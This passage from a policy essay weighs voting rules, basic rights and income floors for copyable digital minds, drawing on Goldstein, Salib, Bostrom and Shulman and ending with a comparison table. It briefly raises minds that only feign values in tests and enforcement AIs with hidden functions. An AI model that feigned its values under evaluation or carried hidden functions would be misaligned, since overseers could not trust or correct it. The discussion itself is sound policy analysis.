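If the law requires new minds to vary at random in their political views, a maker could still produce 100 minds, delete the 50 that didn't agree with it, and have 50 loyal voters at about twice the usual cost of making them. Officials would therefore have to prevent such deletions and run the lottery that assigns the views.

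Goldstein and Salib also suggest giving new minds basic liberal values. Such minds might refuse to vote away other people's rights, but they could still vote with their maker on every tax and budget. Officials would need a way to tell whether a mind sincerely holds these values or only gives good answers in a test.

Many of these rules would probably have to be in the constitution. Goldstein and Salib argue that everyone should prefer rules that prevent competing for votes by copying if the competition is expensive, its outcome is uncertain and it would probably ruin democracy. This argument is persuasive only while the outcome is uncertain, because a party with most of the compute may expect to win. The amendment procedure must also withstand copying, or a large enough lineage of copies could remove every safeguard.

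AI might help enforce such a constitution. Bostrom and Shulman describe "treaty bots", AIs built to carry out an agreement permanently. The less capable party could design the bot and the more capable one inspect it, which reduces the risk of hidden functions that the weaker party could not detect. This arrangement fails if the weaker party cannot build a good enough bot. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many specific permanent choices early, especially any that could remove the will to reverse them. A cap on AI votes that seems prudent when few AIs are persons could be very unjust a century later, so an entrenched cap should have a review date.

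### Basic rights and a floor for each mind

Some protections do not depend on how many votes a mind has. A ban on torture can cover 151 minds as well as one, and the other 99 people lose nothing except the cost of enforcing it. The same is true of bans on copying minds or making them work without their consent. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds may need something like the services that protect children from abuse, because an owner could mistreat them unseen inside a computer.

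A guaranteed income is different, because every new recipient adds to the bill. Suppose a digital mind costs 10 a month to run and the state guarantees each one 12. A lineage that makes 1,000 copies costs the state 12,000 a month and has 2,000 left after paying to run them.

Paying exactly 10 removes this surplus but not the incentive to make copies. If a copy can earn only 6 a month, its maker would normally lose 4 a month by running it, but with the guarantee the lineage gains 6. Even if the state deducted earnings from the payment, the maker would still get copies for free, along with any votes allocated by headcount.

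The surplus can return as minds become cheaper to run. If running costs fall to a sixth of their level in a year, a guarantee of 10 that initially just covered them would leave more than 8 per copy. The state could avoid this by supplying the compute a mind needs instead of money, but copies would still cost their makers nothing.

A floor per lineage would remove the incentive to copy, but 10 a month divided among 151 minds is about 0.07 each, too little for any of them to run full time. As with equal votes, the state must give up a sufficient floor for every mind, free copying, or protection against gains from copying. It could keep the floor by requiring makers to post a bond or by limiting the number of new minds.

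A mixed rule could also guarantee every mind storage but not running time. If storing a mind costs as much as running it at a millionth of human speed, the money that runs one mind at human speed could store a million. A stored mind could resume its life when someone could pay to run it. This would prevent irreversible deletion at little cost, but a mind that nobody ever restarts gains nothing from being stored.

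A state might instead reserve the floor for members of its own community, as states now reserve most welfare for residents. Shulman and Bostrom note that justifying this restriction by social ties would not exclude every digital mind, because people may have closer ties to digital advisers and colleagues than to distant human strangers.

### The main rules compared

The table assumes that officials can enforce each rule and that nobody bribes voters. The blend and the double majority use shares of compute.

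| Rule | Gain from copying | Equality between persons | What a party can buy to gain votes | Effect of efficiency drift | Ease of revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per mind | Up to full control | Equal votes for all minds | Hardware to run copies | The same compute runs more voters | Easy, including for whoever copies most |
| One vote per lineage, divided among copies | None | Equal between lineages, unequal between minds | Nothing, if votes are inalienable | None | Hard, because uncopied people would lose weight |
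| Votes by compute | None | Only if holdings are equal | Hardware | Old units count for too much unless officials update the measure | Hard, because large holders can refuse |
| Fixed shares that people can trade | None | Only at the start, if shares are equal | Shares | None | Hard, because large holders can refuse |
| Blend of heads and shares | At most the headcount part | Partial, and less as others copy | Hardware | Affects both parts | Depends on who gains from a new k |
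| Double majority | A veto, or control for a party with most of the shares | A majority of persons can block but not decide | Hardware | Affects both majorities | Hard, because either majority can refuse |
| Cap on AIs' combined vote | At other AIs' expense, up to the cap | Equal between humans, not between humans and AIs | Hardware to run copies, up to the cap | Copies get cheaper but the cap holds | Hard if the constitution entrenches it |
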